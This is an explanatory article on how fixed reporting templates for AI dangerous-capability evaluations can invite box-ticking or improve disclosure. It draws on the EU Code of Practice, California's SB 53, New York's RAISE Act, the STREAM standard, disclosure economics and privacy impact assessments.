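# Box-ticking risk in fixed reporting templates for AI evaluations

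## What is a reporting template for AI evaluations, and what counts as box-ticking?

A reporting template for AI evaluations is a document with set fields that every developer fills in, in the same order, to report how it tested a model for safety. The tests discussed here are dangerous capability evaluations, which are structured checks of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Since 2025, the EU, California and New York have adopted rules on what these reports must contain, and researchers have proposed organizing the contents into uniform fields.

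Uniform fields make reports easier to compare, but they carry two risks. One is box-ticking, where a developer's answer meets the wording of a field but gives the reader little or nothing to judge by. The other is an outdated risk taxonomy, the list of risk categories under which a developer must test and report. New capabilities may fall outside a list that lawmakers or standard-setters fixed years earlier.

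### Why outsiders depend on the report

Most of the dangerous-capability evaluations in model reports are benchmarks. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, mark its answers against a key or rubric, and compare its score with those of human experts or earlier models.

Readers can learn little about a model's abilities from a score alone. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. It may lack the knowledge to answer the rest, but its safety training may also have led it to refuse some questions, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A reader who does not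 know what the testers tried cannot tell whether 40% is close to the model's limit or far below it.

Outsiders can rarely find out for themselves, because usually only the developer and any evaluator it invites can test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off, and many of the tests are private. Even when a test is public, a developer may change it before reporting a score. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant the new score wasn't comparable with published multiple-choice scores.

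Governments use this evidence to decide how cautious to be, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that poor evidence can make them too cautious or not cautious enough. The stakes are highest when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer can seldom undo that decision.

### What developers must report now

A reporting rule can prescribe a form with fields to fill in. It can also list the topics a report must cover and leave the order, length and wording to the developer. Or it can require an account of the tests and leave the rest to free text. Most current rules list topics, and the developer writes free text under each one.

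The most detailed list is in the EU Code of Practice of July 2025, which gives developers of general-purpose AI models one voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not adhere to the Code must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information and model recalls, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

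Under Commitment 7 of the Code, developers of the most advanced models prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives the required contents:

- a description of the model, its training, its versions and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything);
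- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baseline, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the safety and security measures, and of the limits of the safety measures;
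- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for having used none;
- news of developments that change the wider risk picture, for example that humans can no longer follow a model's written reasoning as well as before.

This is a list of contents, and some items leave developers less discretion over what to report than others. The requirement to attach five random samples leaves little. The item on "how the model was elicited" leaves much more, even though an appendix requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Code does include one real form, the Model Documentation Form, which first appeared in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but it covers basic facts about a model, not its safety tests.

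The Code also gives the AI Office more information than the public. The Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and can ask for more samples. The public receives a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. An answer that would satisfy a regulator with the full report may therefore appear as a single sentence in the public summary.

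California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, takes the opposite approach and puts publication first. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, shows two layers of transparency reporting. Every frontier developer must publish seven items with each new model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own published safety framework.

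The seven basic items come close to being fields, since a reader can see at once whether, say, a release date is there. The four summaries matter far more to anyone worried about catastrophe, but the statute leaves them almost entirely open. It sets no length or level of detail for them and does not mention elicitation. A developer can meet the whole duty in its usual system card. The final text is further from the legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", than from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, which noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

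Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). All frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports, and Wiley notes that a system card or model card can satisfy this requirement. So New York, too, will start with a list of what reports must contain rather than a set form.

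The state's Department of Financial Services might still add detail. It has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and a week later the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor that would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors.

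### STREAM, a template in the full sense

No law examined so far has a form for reporting dangerous capability evaluations, but researchers published one in 2025, called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). They work at organisations including METR and SecureBio, which both evaluate AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups and a three-page template that developers can fill in.

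| Group | Criteria | An example of what a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and whether anyone checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times the testers ran the test, and how uncertain the score is |
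| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, and who they were |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, the criteria about human and automated graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 of the 28 criteria.

A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies, and nothing for each it does not satisfy. McCaslin and colleagues define full and partial satisfaction separately. For example, a developer earns half a point for stating how many questions the model faced. If those questions came from a longer test, the developer earns the full point only by also giving the length of the original and explaining how it picked the subset. This extra requirement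 guards against developers shortening a test in a way that makes a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure whether outsiders have what they need to reach their own judgement. A high score does not mean that a model is safe, or even that the test was good. A developer could run a badly flawed test, describe every flaw, and earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues also designed the standard to resist what they call superficial compliance, which is very close to box-ticking.

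### What box-ticking is, and what it is not

Whether an answer is box-ticking, as defined above, depends on the answer itself and not on anyone's motives. An overworked safety team rushing to meet a launch date can produce such an answer as easily as a lawyer who wants to disclose as little as possible. Several other things look similar, and a regulator would need to treat each of them differently.

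A blank field is the easiest to handle because readers can see that something is missing and ask for it. A box-ticked answer hides the gap, so in practice it can be worse than a blank field.

The law already deals with false answers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements that a developer made in good faith. An empty answer, such as "We take elicitation seriously", will often escape that rule because it contains so little that could be false.

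A justified redaction also withholds information, but readers can see that something is missing, what kind of thing it is, and why. Under SB 53, a developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. STREAM does not penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent party attests that it has received and checked them. This matters particularly in biology, where a complete answer might help an attacker.

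Boilerplate, the concept closest to box-ticking, is standard text that could appear unchanged in another organisation's report or in last year's. Much of it is box-ticking, but not all. A developer whose picture of the likely attacker has not changed may sensibly reuse last year's description, and a reader still learns from it. Box-ticking can also be newly written, as when a paragraph about one model sounds specific but the reader learns nothing from it.

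A simple test catches most cases of box-ticking. If a sentence could appear unchanged in another developer's report once the company and model names are removed, it probably carries little information about that company or model.

The test fails some useful sentences. "We did not compare the model with human experts" could appear in many reports, and it is a useful admission in each. Under STREAM, a developer that used a standard open-source tool to run its model as an agent need only name the tool, and several developers might name the same one. So when a sentence fails the test, it helps to ask whether the developer would have had to write something else if the facts had been different. The admission about human experts passes this second test, because a developer that had made the comparison could not truthfully have written it. "We take elicitation seriously" fails, because a developer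 could write it regardless of how much work it had done on elicitation.

### One field, answered three ways

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has tested a new model on 200 questions about failed virology experiments. Before the test, Larkfield wrote that a score below 50% would count as evidence that the model cannot give expert-level laboratory advice. The model scored 46%. One field in the reporting template reads, "Describe how you elicited the model's best performance on this test."

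Larkfield could answer:

> "We follow industry best practice in elicitation and are confident that our results reflect the model's true capabilities."

Any developer could give this empty answer, and it shows only that somebody filled in the field. The testers may have worked for a month, or they may have pasted in each question once and counted refusals as wrong answers. A careful reader should treat 46% as a score the model can reach, and give no weight to its being below 50%.

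Now suppose that Larkfield writes this instead, and that every word is true:

> "We used prompt engineering, custom fine-tuning and scaffolding, and gave the model access to tools."

Scaffolding is software that lets a model work through a task in steps, and fine-tuning is extra training on selected examples. The reader can now rule out the least thorough approach, a single plain prompt, but not much else. "Custom fine-tuning" could mean an afternoon with fifty examples or two months with fifty thousand, and the model might have had access to a calculator or the whole scientific literature. McCaslin and colleagues likewise write that reporting the use of "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than specifying the data and methods.

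This kind of answer is harder to deal with than the empty one. It is accurate and sounds technical, so a regulator looking for false statements will find nothing to object to. Two more vague clauses might be enough to earn it half a point under STREAM, which at that level requires a list of the methods and brief descriptions of the prompting and the sampling (how many answers the testers drew from the model, and how they chose among them).

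Finally, Larkfield could write:

> "We took a version of the model without refusal training, fine-tuned it on 2,400 corrected laboratory protocols, and gave it a literature search tool. It scored 37% with one attempt per question. When we used the answer key to pick the best attempt, it scored 43% with four attempts and 46% with eight. We stopped there because of cost. Two engineers spent nine working days on this test."

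Doubling the number of attempts from four to eight added three points, so the reader can now estimate the effect of further attempts. If that trend continued, the model would reach 49% with 16 attempts and 52% with 32, which is above Larkfield's own threshold. If so, the reassuring result depends on how many attempts the budget allowed.

A reader could also argue the opposite, that 37% may be closer to the truth for a novice in a laboratory, because Larkfield used the answer key to pick the best attempt and a novice has no answer key. The reader can't tell from the answer which interpretation is right, but can tell what to ask for next, such as a run with 32 attempts or one in which the model has to choose its own best answer. A regulator can also compare nine days of work by two engineers with the effort it would expect from a determined attacker.

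Even this answer would miss full marks under STREAM, which also requires details such as the sampling settings and the limit on computing time. The answer also gives Larkfield's critics a good argument against the company's own safety conclusion, one that either of the vaguer answers would have hidden.

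## Why might a fixed form weaken disclosure, and why might it strengthen it?

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could have put any of its three answers in the same field, and the empty one would have been the easiest and safest. A developer will usually write a full answer only if it gains by doing so or loses by not doing so. Critics of fixed forms think they make the empty answer more attractive, while supporters think developers would be more embarrassed to give an empty answer on a form.

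### How a form can weaken a report

A team testing a model has limited time before launch. If a regulator or a journalist counts completed fields, the team earns credit for completing the last field but none for investigating strange behaviour that no field covers. Over several releases, the team shifts its time towards the items that are counted, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The report may look more complete every year while the testing behind it becomes less thorough. Google and Microsoft both made versions of this argument against the EU Code of Practice in early 2025.

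Legal review can also make the wording vaguer. A company's lawyers may prefer a general sentence that nobody can disprove to a specific one that could turn out to be wrong and that a plaintiff could quote. Laws against false statements, such as the prohibition in SB 53, add to this pressure. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study laws that require developers to describe their training data. They expect some developers to respond with lists of thousands of sources in no useful order, or with categories as vague as "publicly available online content". They also point to American food labels. More products listed sesame after producers had to declare it as an allergen, because declaring it needlessly was less risky than leaving it out. A developer could likewise fill a limitations field with every limitation it can think of, leaving the reader to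 guess which ones matter.

Lawyers may also discourage staff from studying a risk in the first place. An early version of the EU Code would have required a developer's Model Report to match the material it had used internally to decide on a release. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), some respondents warned that this rule could lead legal departments to "require strict approval before staff research systemic risks". The independent chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code dropped the rule and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about questions on internal governance, since a company that must publish what it finds may prefer not to look too closely. Both warnings are predictions with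 no documented cases, but the harm would be serious because a regulator can ask a company to describe a test more specifically but may never learn of a question that lawyers discouraged anyone from studying.

The required minimum may also become the maximum. Once a form defines what is enough, reporting anything extra creates legal exposure and gives information to competitors, but earns no credit with the regulator. Suppose that before the form exists, five developers report 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 useful details about a test, an average of 15. The form requires 12, and all five then report 12. The two least open developers now report more, and the reports are easier to compare, but the average has fallen to 12 and the most open developer has gone from 25 details to 12. Whether this happens depends on why the more open developers reported so much before. Those who wanted to impress customers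 or other researchers still have that reason after the form is introduced.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal, a list of fifteen questions about the models that developers use internally. They warn that developers might treat any such standard "as a ceiling rather than a floor". They respond by stressing that the list is incomplete and that others should improve it, but this is a weak defence because a developer can ignore the caveat without penalty. They also recommend prioritising four of the questions, because these offer the most benefit for the least burden. This is sensible advice for a company that would otherwise answer none, but a company that had planned to answer ten could take it as permission to stop at four.

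### When companies decide what counts as compliance

The mechanisms so far take the rule as given and look at how developers respond. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, studied how companies can change the meaning of the rule itself. She called this legal endogeneity: the law that is supposed to constrain companies from outside takes its content from ideas that arise inside them. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains the theory and applies it to privacy departments. In outline, it works like this:

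1. A legislature passes a law with an unclear duty.
2. Lawyers, compliance staff and consultants work out what the duty means in practice. They tend to think in terms of efficiency and of lowering the company's legal risk.
3. The company adopts visible signs of compliance, such as a policy, a training course or a checklist.
4. Other companies do the same, and the signs become normal.
5. Judges and policymakers begin to treat the signs as best practice, or accept them as a defence.

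In the end, a company with the right paperwork counts as complying with the law, whether or not the paperwork advances the law's original purpose. Edelman developed the theory from American law on race and sex discrimination at work, where companies had produced ineffective training, weak policies and diversity offices without power.

This process could easily start with dangerous capability evaluations. The second draft of the EU Code called for "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which it defined as matching the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable ones. The people who know most about those techniques work for the developers. A regulator learns much of what it knows about normal practice from the developers' reports, so if the five leading companies each describe their elicitation in two sentences, two sentences may come to look adequate.

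Some supporters of disclosure count the last step of Edelman's sequence as a benefit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues that industry-wide standards would let companies show that they follow best practice, and so might reduce their liability. That gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it could also let weak practices protect them from liability. The report pairs its standards with verification by outside parties. Waldman, however, counts toothless audits among the empty signs of compliance. An outside check would help only if the checker examined the tests themselves as well as the paperwork.

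Legal endogeneity begins with an unclear duty, so it can also be an argument for precise forms, which leave companies less to interpret. Waldman replies that where privacy rules are clear, they are so concerned with process that software can generate the paper trail. The value of a precise field therefore depends on what it requires. A developer can answer "Describe your elicitation policy" with a document that its compliance staff wrote once, but somebody has to run the test to answer "Give the score after one, four and eight attempts per question".

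### How a form can strengthen a report

A fixed form can make omissions easier to notice. A reader of a long free-text report may miss that the developer never compared the model with human experts, but a blank line for human baselines is obvious. Shen and colleagues criticise California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers to post information about their training data, on similar grounds. They argue that the law's lack of a common format makes monitoring "exceptionally difficult", and they recommend a common format and a single website for all companies' disclosures.

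A form can also stop a developer from reporting only flattering results. A company that ran ten tests and writes freely can describe only the three that went well. This is harder if the form lists all ten by name, or requires the company to state how many tests it ran and account for each. The protection depends on the form determining which tests the developer must report. If the developer chooses which tests to fill in a form for, it can still leave out the ones that went badly.

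Uniform answers also allow comparison, which is the benefit Bommasani and colleagues emphasize most. They argue that if every company discloses its safety measures and somebody verifies them, deviations "would be apparent" and could attract scrutiny, so companies would compete to be safer. They draw on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators. The developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects once in use. Researchers could not have calculated these averages if each developer had reported on different topics. However, Shen and colleagues find it unclear what some of the index's indicators are meant to achieve, and a developer could raise its score by publishing facts that nobody needs.

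Comparing companies doesn't always raise standards. Charnock and colleagues warn of "marginal risk arguments", in which a developer defends its internal governance as good enough by pointing to a competitor whose governance is weaker. A uniform form would supply evidence for that argument as readily as for a league table. Whether comparison raises or lowers standards probably depends on whether readers compare each company with the best in the industry or with the worst.

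A fixed form may also make reports cheaper to write. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposed disclosures to come at the start, when a company makes an inventory of its internal models and sets up a routine, but they did not study the staff time or money involved. Later reports could reuse model cards, test results and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Reuse also has a drawback. They describe a proposal under which a quarterly report on a system whose risks have barely changed could mostly reaffirm the previous safety case. This would avoid an unnecessary rewrite, but readers would need some way to tell whether the company had checked that nothing had changed or had just copied last quarter's text.

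### When silence is bad news

There is an argument from economics that developers can be expected to disclose their results even if no form or law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it separately in 1981. In a simple example, every developer has a test result between 0 (alarming) and 100 (reassuring), and the results are spread evenly across that range. A developer can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

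At first, readers assume that a silent developer has an average result of 50. Every developer above 50 therefore publishes to show that it did better. The results still hidden lie between 0 and 50, so readers lower their estimate for a silent developer to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too. This repeats until only a developer with the very worst result has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers assume that any silent developer has that result.

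In practice, many developers stay silent, partly because AI testing often fails to meet the conditions on which the argument depends.

One condition is that publishing costs nothing. If it costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, for example through lost trade secrets or legal exposure, the process stops at 20. A developer with a result of 20 would be left with 10, which is what readers already assume about the silent developers. If the cost is 30 points, the process stops at 60, and more than half of all developers say nothing. Shen and colleagues describe such costs under AB 2013. A company that discloses its data sources may invite lawsuits over copyright or privacy, while violating the disclosure rule carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500, so a company may rationally prefer the penalty. A developer with a worrying result on a biology test might make a similar calculation.

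Readers must also know that the developer has a result to hide. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test, that readers cannot tell which, and that readers would give an untested model the average score of 50. Developers with bad results can then hide among those with none. Even if publishing is free, the process stops at a score of about 41, and the developers that scored lower, about two-fifths of those that ran the test, stay quiet.

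The ban on lying also needs enforcement. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, even though the producers had filled in the labels' uniform fields.

A form can repair some of these failures. A field that asks "Did you run this test?" separates developers that have no result from those that are hiding one, at least if they answer truthfully. A fixed list of questions also shows readers what a developer could have told them. But a form does little to reduce the harm to a developer from publishing bad news, and it allows vague but true answers, such as Larkfield's mention of "custom fine-tuning", which the original argument leaves out. If readers give such an answer no more credit than a blank, the pressure to disclose returns. If they give it half credit, every developer whose details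 deserve less than half will prefer to stay vague.

### A model with two tasks

A small model helps show what the two sides disagree about. It follows the approach of a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on what happens when a person has several tasks and an employer can measure some of them better than others.

A developer divides its effort between the form, *f*, and the substance, *s*. Effort on the form means producing complete answers in the expected style. Effort on substance means testing the model well and working out what the results mean. The developer receives a reward of *a* for each unit of effort on the form and *b* for each unit on substance. These rewards could include a regulator's approval, a good reputation or the staff's own satisfaction. The total cost of the effort is

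(*f*² + *s*²)/2 + *kfs*

where *k* lies between −1 and 1. The last term links the two tasks. If *k* is positive, work on the form makes work on substance more costly, for instance because the same three people do both before the same deadline. If *k* is negative, each task makes the other cheaper. A team that has to report the score after each number of attempts will keep better logs, and with better logs it can find mistakes in its tests.

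The developer keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two conditions:

*a* = *f* + *ks*

*b* = *s* + *kf*

Solving them for substance gives

*s* = (*b* − *ka*)/(1 − *k*²)

Suppose a regulator introduces a form and doubles the reward for completing it, from *a* = 0.4 to *a* = 0.8, while the reward for substance stays at *b* = 0.4. These numbers are made up for illustration.

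| How the tasks interact | Effort on substance when *a* = 0.4 | Effort on substance when *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 0.27 | 0 |
| They don't affect each other (*k* = 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| They support each other (*k* = −0.5) | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The same reform eliminates the substance in the first row and increases it by a third in the last. The rows differ only in *k*, and the dispute over forms is largely about whether *k* is positive or negative. Companies that complain that paperwork keeps their safety staff from safety work are claiming that it is positive. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to fill in reports with little effort from tests and safety cases they already have, which amounts to claiming that *k* is negative.

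A fixed form could strengthen disclosure through some fields and weaken it through others. A team that has to report how uncertain a score is may need to run the test several times, which is good practice anyway, while writing a page on the company's philosophy of risk takes time away from testing. The overall effect depends on the mix of fields, which a regulator can change.

A regulator can also raise the reward for substance. In the first row, with *a* at 0.8, raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.6 brings substance back to 0.27. But somebody has to recognise good testing to reward it, and that is much harder than counting completed fields. Holmström and Milgrom's conclusion supports the critics, since they found that when nobody can measure an important task, it may be better to weaken the rewards for tasks that are easy to measure. In this example, with *k* = 0.5 and no reward for the form, the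 developer would put 0.40 into substance, more than under either version of the form.

However, the model does not account for readers. Some of the effort spent on the form makes existing tests easier for outsiders to understand, so the public could still be better informed despite a modest loss of substance. The model also includes only one developer, so it cannot capture the pressure that comes from comparing developers.

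### The dispute over indicators in the EU Code

The second draft of the EU Code, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025, attached key performance indicators to many of its commitments. Most were percentages with a target. The chairs described the indicators as preliminary and asked for feedback. They also wrote that indicators should withstand attempts to circumvent them, and that the Code should avoid unnecessary proxies, meaning things that are easy to measure and stand in for what matters.

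Even so, several of the indicators were proxies. The table lists five, each with a way a developer might have met the target without producing better evidence.

| Indicator in the second draft | Target | How a developer might meet it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% | Leave the weaker evaluations out of the report |
| Engineering hours on elicitation for the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | Log more hours, or split the largest project in two |
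| Share of reported evaluations for the highest risk tier that somebody has reproduced | 50% | Reproduce the easiest ones |
| Share of reported evaluations with a statement of uncertainty | 100% | Add a standard margin of error that ignores weak elicitation |
| Exploratory safety research as a share of all research hours, for larger companies | 10% | Relabel existing research |

The first is the most troubling because it would have rewarded a developer for reporting less. If a company has run ten evaluations for its most serious risk and seven are state of the art, its share is 70%, which misses the target. If it leaves two of the three weaker evaluations out of the report, its share rises to seven out of eight, or 88%, which meets the target but gives the reader two fewer pieces of evidence.

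Industry objected to the indicators, mostly in more general terms. The German parliament's lobbying register shows that Google Germany GmbH sent the finance ministry an unsigned two-page Google paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, on 17 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). In it, Google said that the indicators "set perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety". Google did not name any indicator or describe an incentive, so the paper is weak evidence, although the charge fits at least one indicator in the table.

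Microsoft was more specific. Its paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, is also unsigned, but Lobbyregister (2025) lists it under a registration number that belongs to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH (Lobbyregister, *Internationale KI Governance und Aufsichtsstrukturen*, 2025). Microsoft argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating work such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a good objection, because a company could miss the target by becoming more efficient. If a developer's largest non-safety project takes 40,000 hours and the target for elicitation is therefore 30,000, an elicitation team that uses new tools to do the same work in 10,000 hours would fall short.

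Microsoft also objected to having companies assess and report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. It expected this to divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". In the model, this amounts to claiming that *k* is positive. Microsoft was well placed to know, but it had an interest in lighter duties and gave no figures for the staff time involved.

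A third paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, came from several unnamed model providers. Google sent it to the ministry for digital affairs and transport on 25 February, according to the register. The providers warned that many of the commitments and indicators could hold back emerging best practice. They also asked the drafters to separate the measures that count towards legal compliance from those that go beyond the AI Act and are only encouraged. Any company that wants legal certainty would ask for this, but so would one that plans to do the minimum.

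Their suggested alternatives make the case for forms look stronger. In the part of the Code on basic model documentation, they proposed that a provider could replace its description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out", because they feared that full results would expose trade secrets. Such a statement is very close to Larkfield's empty answer. They also wanted to promise only to consider the AI Office's future templates, not to follow them. On copyright, they and Microsoft opposed measures that would require companies to prove compliance proactively, and preferred an approach based on suitable policies. Edelman's theory would predict this preference for policies over proof.

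The chairs removed the indicators in March 2025. They wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. Neither their opening statement nor their drafting plan gives a reason. They may have found the objections convincing, since they kept the warning about unnecessary proxies, or they may have given way to pressure, or both. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code, as reported in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

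Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital industry associations still found the reporting duties in the third draft too cumbersome after the indicators were removed. They called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step. For them, at least, the burden of reporting was a separate problem from the incentives that numerical targets create.

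The chairs dropped numerical targets but added the Model Documentation Form in the same draft, so the episode was not a defeat for forms in general. A field works differently from a target even when both concern the same number. The nine working days in Larkfield's full answer were useful to the reader partly because Larkfield had no reason to inflate the figure. If the company had needed to reach 75% of the hours on some other project, the figure would have become a target, and a reader would have had to ask what the engineers actually did in those nine days.

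California's legislature endorsed standardised reporting in its findings for SB 53, but not in the duties the statute imposes. Bommasani and colleagues published the fullest argument for such reporting in June 2025, before the bill passed. They think disclosure is often insufficient for accountability and needs verification as well, an approach they call "trust but verify". Shen and colleagues agree, and warn lawmakers against requiring disclosures that nobody can check.

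These supporters are not fully independent of one another, or of the EU process. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, co-wrote Shen and colleagues' paper, and was a vice-chair for the EU Code while its drafters added the indicators and then removed them. His working group dealt with transparency and copyright, not with the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so his role in the Code is little evidence of his view of the indicators. But because he worked on both the California report and Shen and colleagues' paper, their shared case for standardised reporting should count as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

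## Did privacy impact assessments become paperwork?

Since the 1990s, governments have asked organisations to write privacy impact assessments, which analyse how a project would affect people's privacy and what could reduce the harm. Researchers have found many assessments with little substance, but they have much less evidence on whether forms caused the problem.

### From handbooks to templates

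The idea of a privacy impact assessment goes back at least to the 1970s, but Warren, Bayley and colleagues, in *Privacy Impact Assessments*, date its systematic development to North America and Australia in the mid-1990s. Public bodies were the main users, often as they moved services online. Warren and colleagues wrote the first British handbook for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which launched it in December 2007. A month earlier, the tax authority had lost a set of child benefit records. The government responded to the loss in 2008 by making assessments compulsory for its central departments.

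The United States had already done this for federal agencies in the E-Government Act of 2002. As Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, explain, an agency must carry out an assessment when it develops or buys technology that handles personal information. Section 208 of the act lists seven things to cover:

- what information the agency will collect;
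- why it is collecting it;
- how it will use it;
- with whom it will share it;
- what notice people will get, and what chance to consent;
- how the agency will secure the information;
- whether the agency is creating a formal system of records under the Privacy Act.

A senior official must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it if practicable. Like SB 53, the act lists topics but provides no form. The seven topics are mostly descriptive, so an agency could cover them all truthfully without weighing the risk or considering a less intrusive design. The White House budget office added a better item in its 2003 guidance. It told agencies to identify the choices they made as a result of the assessment, so an agency that changed nothing has to admit that or invent a change.

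The EU's version is the data protection impact assessment. Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies as well as public bodies to complete one before they handle personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four minimum elements: a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to individuals, and the planned safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. An organisation that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

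Neither law prescribes a format, so regulators, companies and consultants created their own. Warren and colleagues decided against a single form for the UK because projects ranged from updating a small firm's database to rebuilding the health service's computer systems. Their handbook instead began with screening questions, 11 to decide whether a project needed a full assessment and 15 more to decide whether it needed a small one. France's regulator published templates and a software tool, and Nokia developed its own template. Warren and colleagues also report scepticism about "cookie cutter" assessments, in which a consultant used the same template for very different clients.

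### What 45 studies found

Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, reviewed the research on how assessments are used in practice. They searched four databases in November 2023, screened 746 results, followed up citations, and ended with 45 studies. Thirty contained original research, and the others were mostly practitioners' accounts of their own experience, including some from Siemens and Vodafone.

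The studies describe real benefits. A team that starts early can find a privacy problem while the design is still easy to change. Staff have to justify each collection of data, and engineers get a practical way to turn legal principles into specific controls. An interview study of data protection officers in the Netherlands found that reports improved when the people responsible, such as project owners and security officers, had to sign off on them.

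The list of failures is longer. Some organisations carried out assessments only to get the duty out of the way, then put them "on a shelf". Others began after they had fixed the design and spent most of the money. Many considered risks to the organisation but neglected risks to the people whose data it held. One consultant described tense negotiations in which clients wanted final reports worded to mask the core issues, so that critics could make less use of them. Wording a report this way is box-ticking in the strict sense, because the document covers the subject but is deliberately uninformative.

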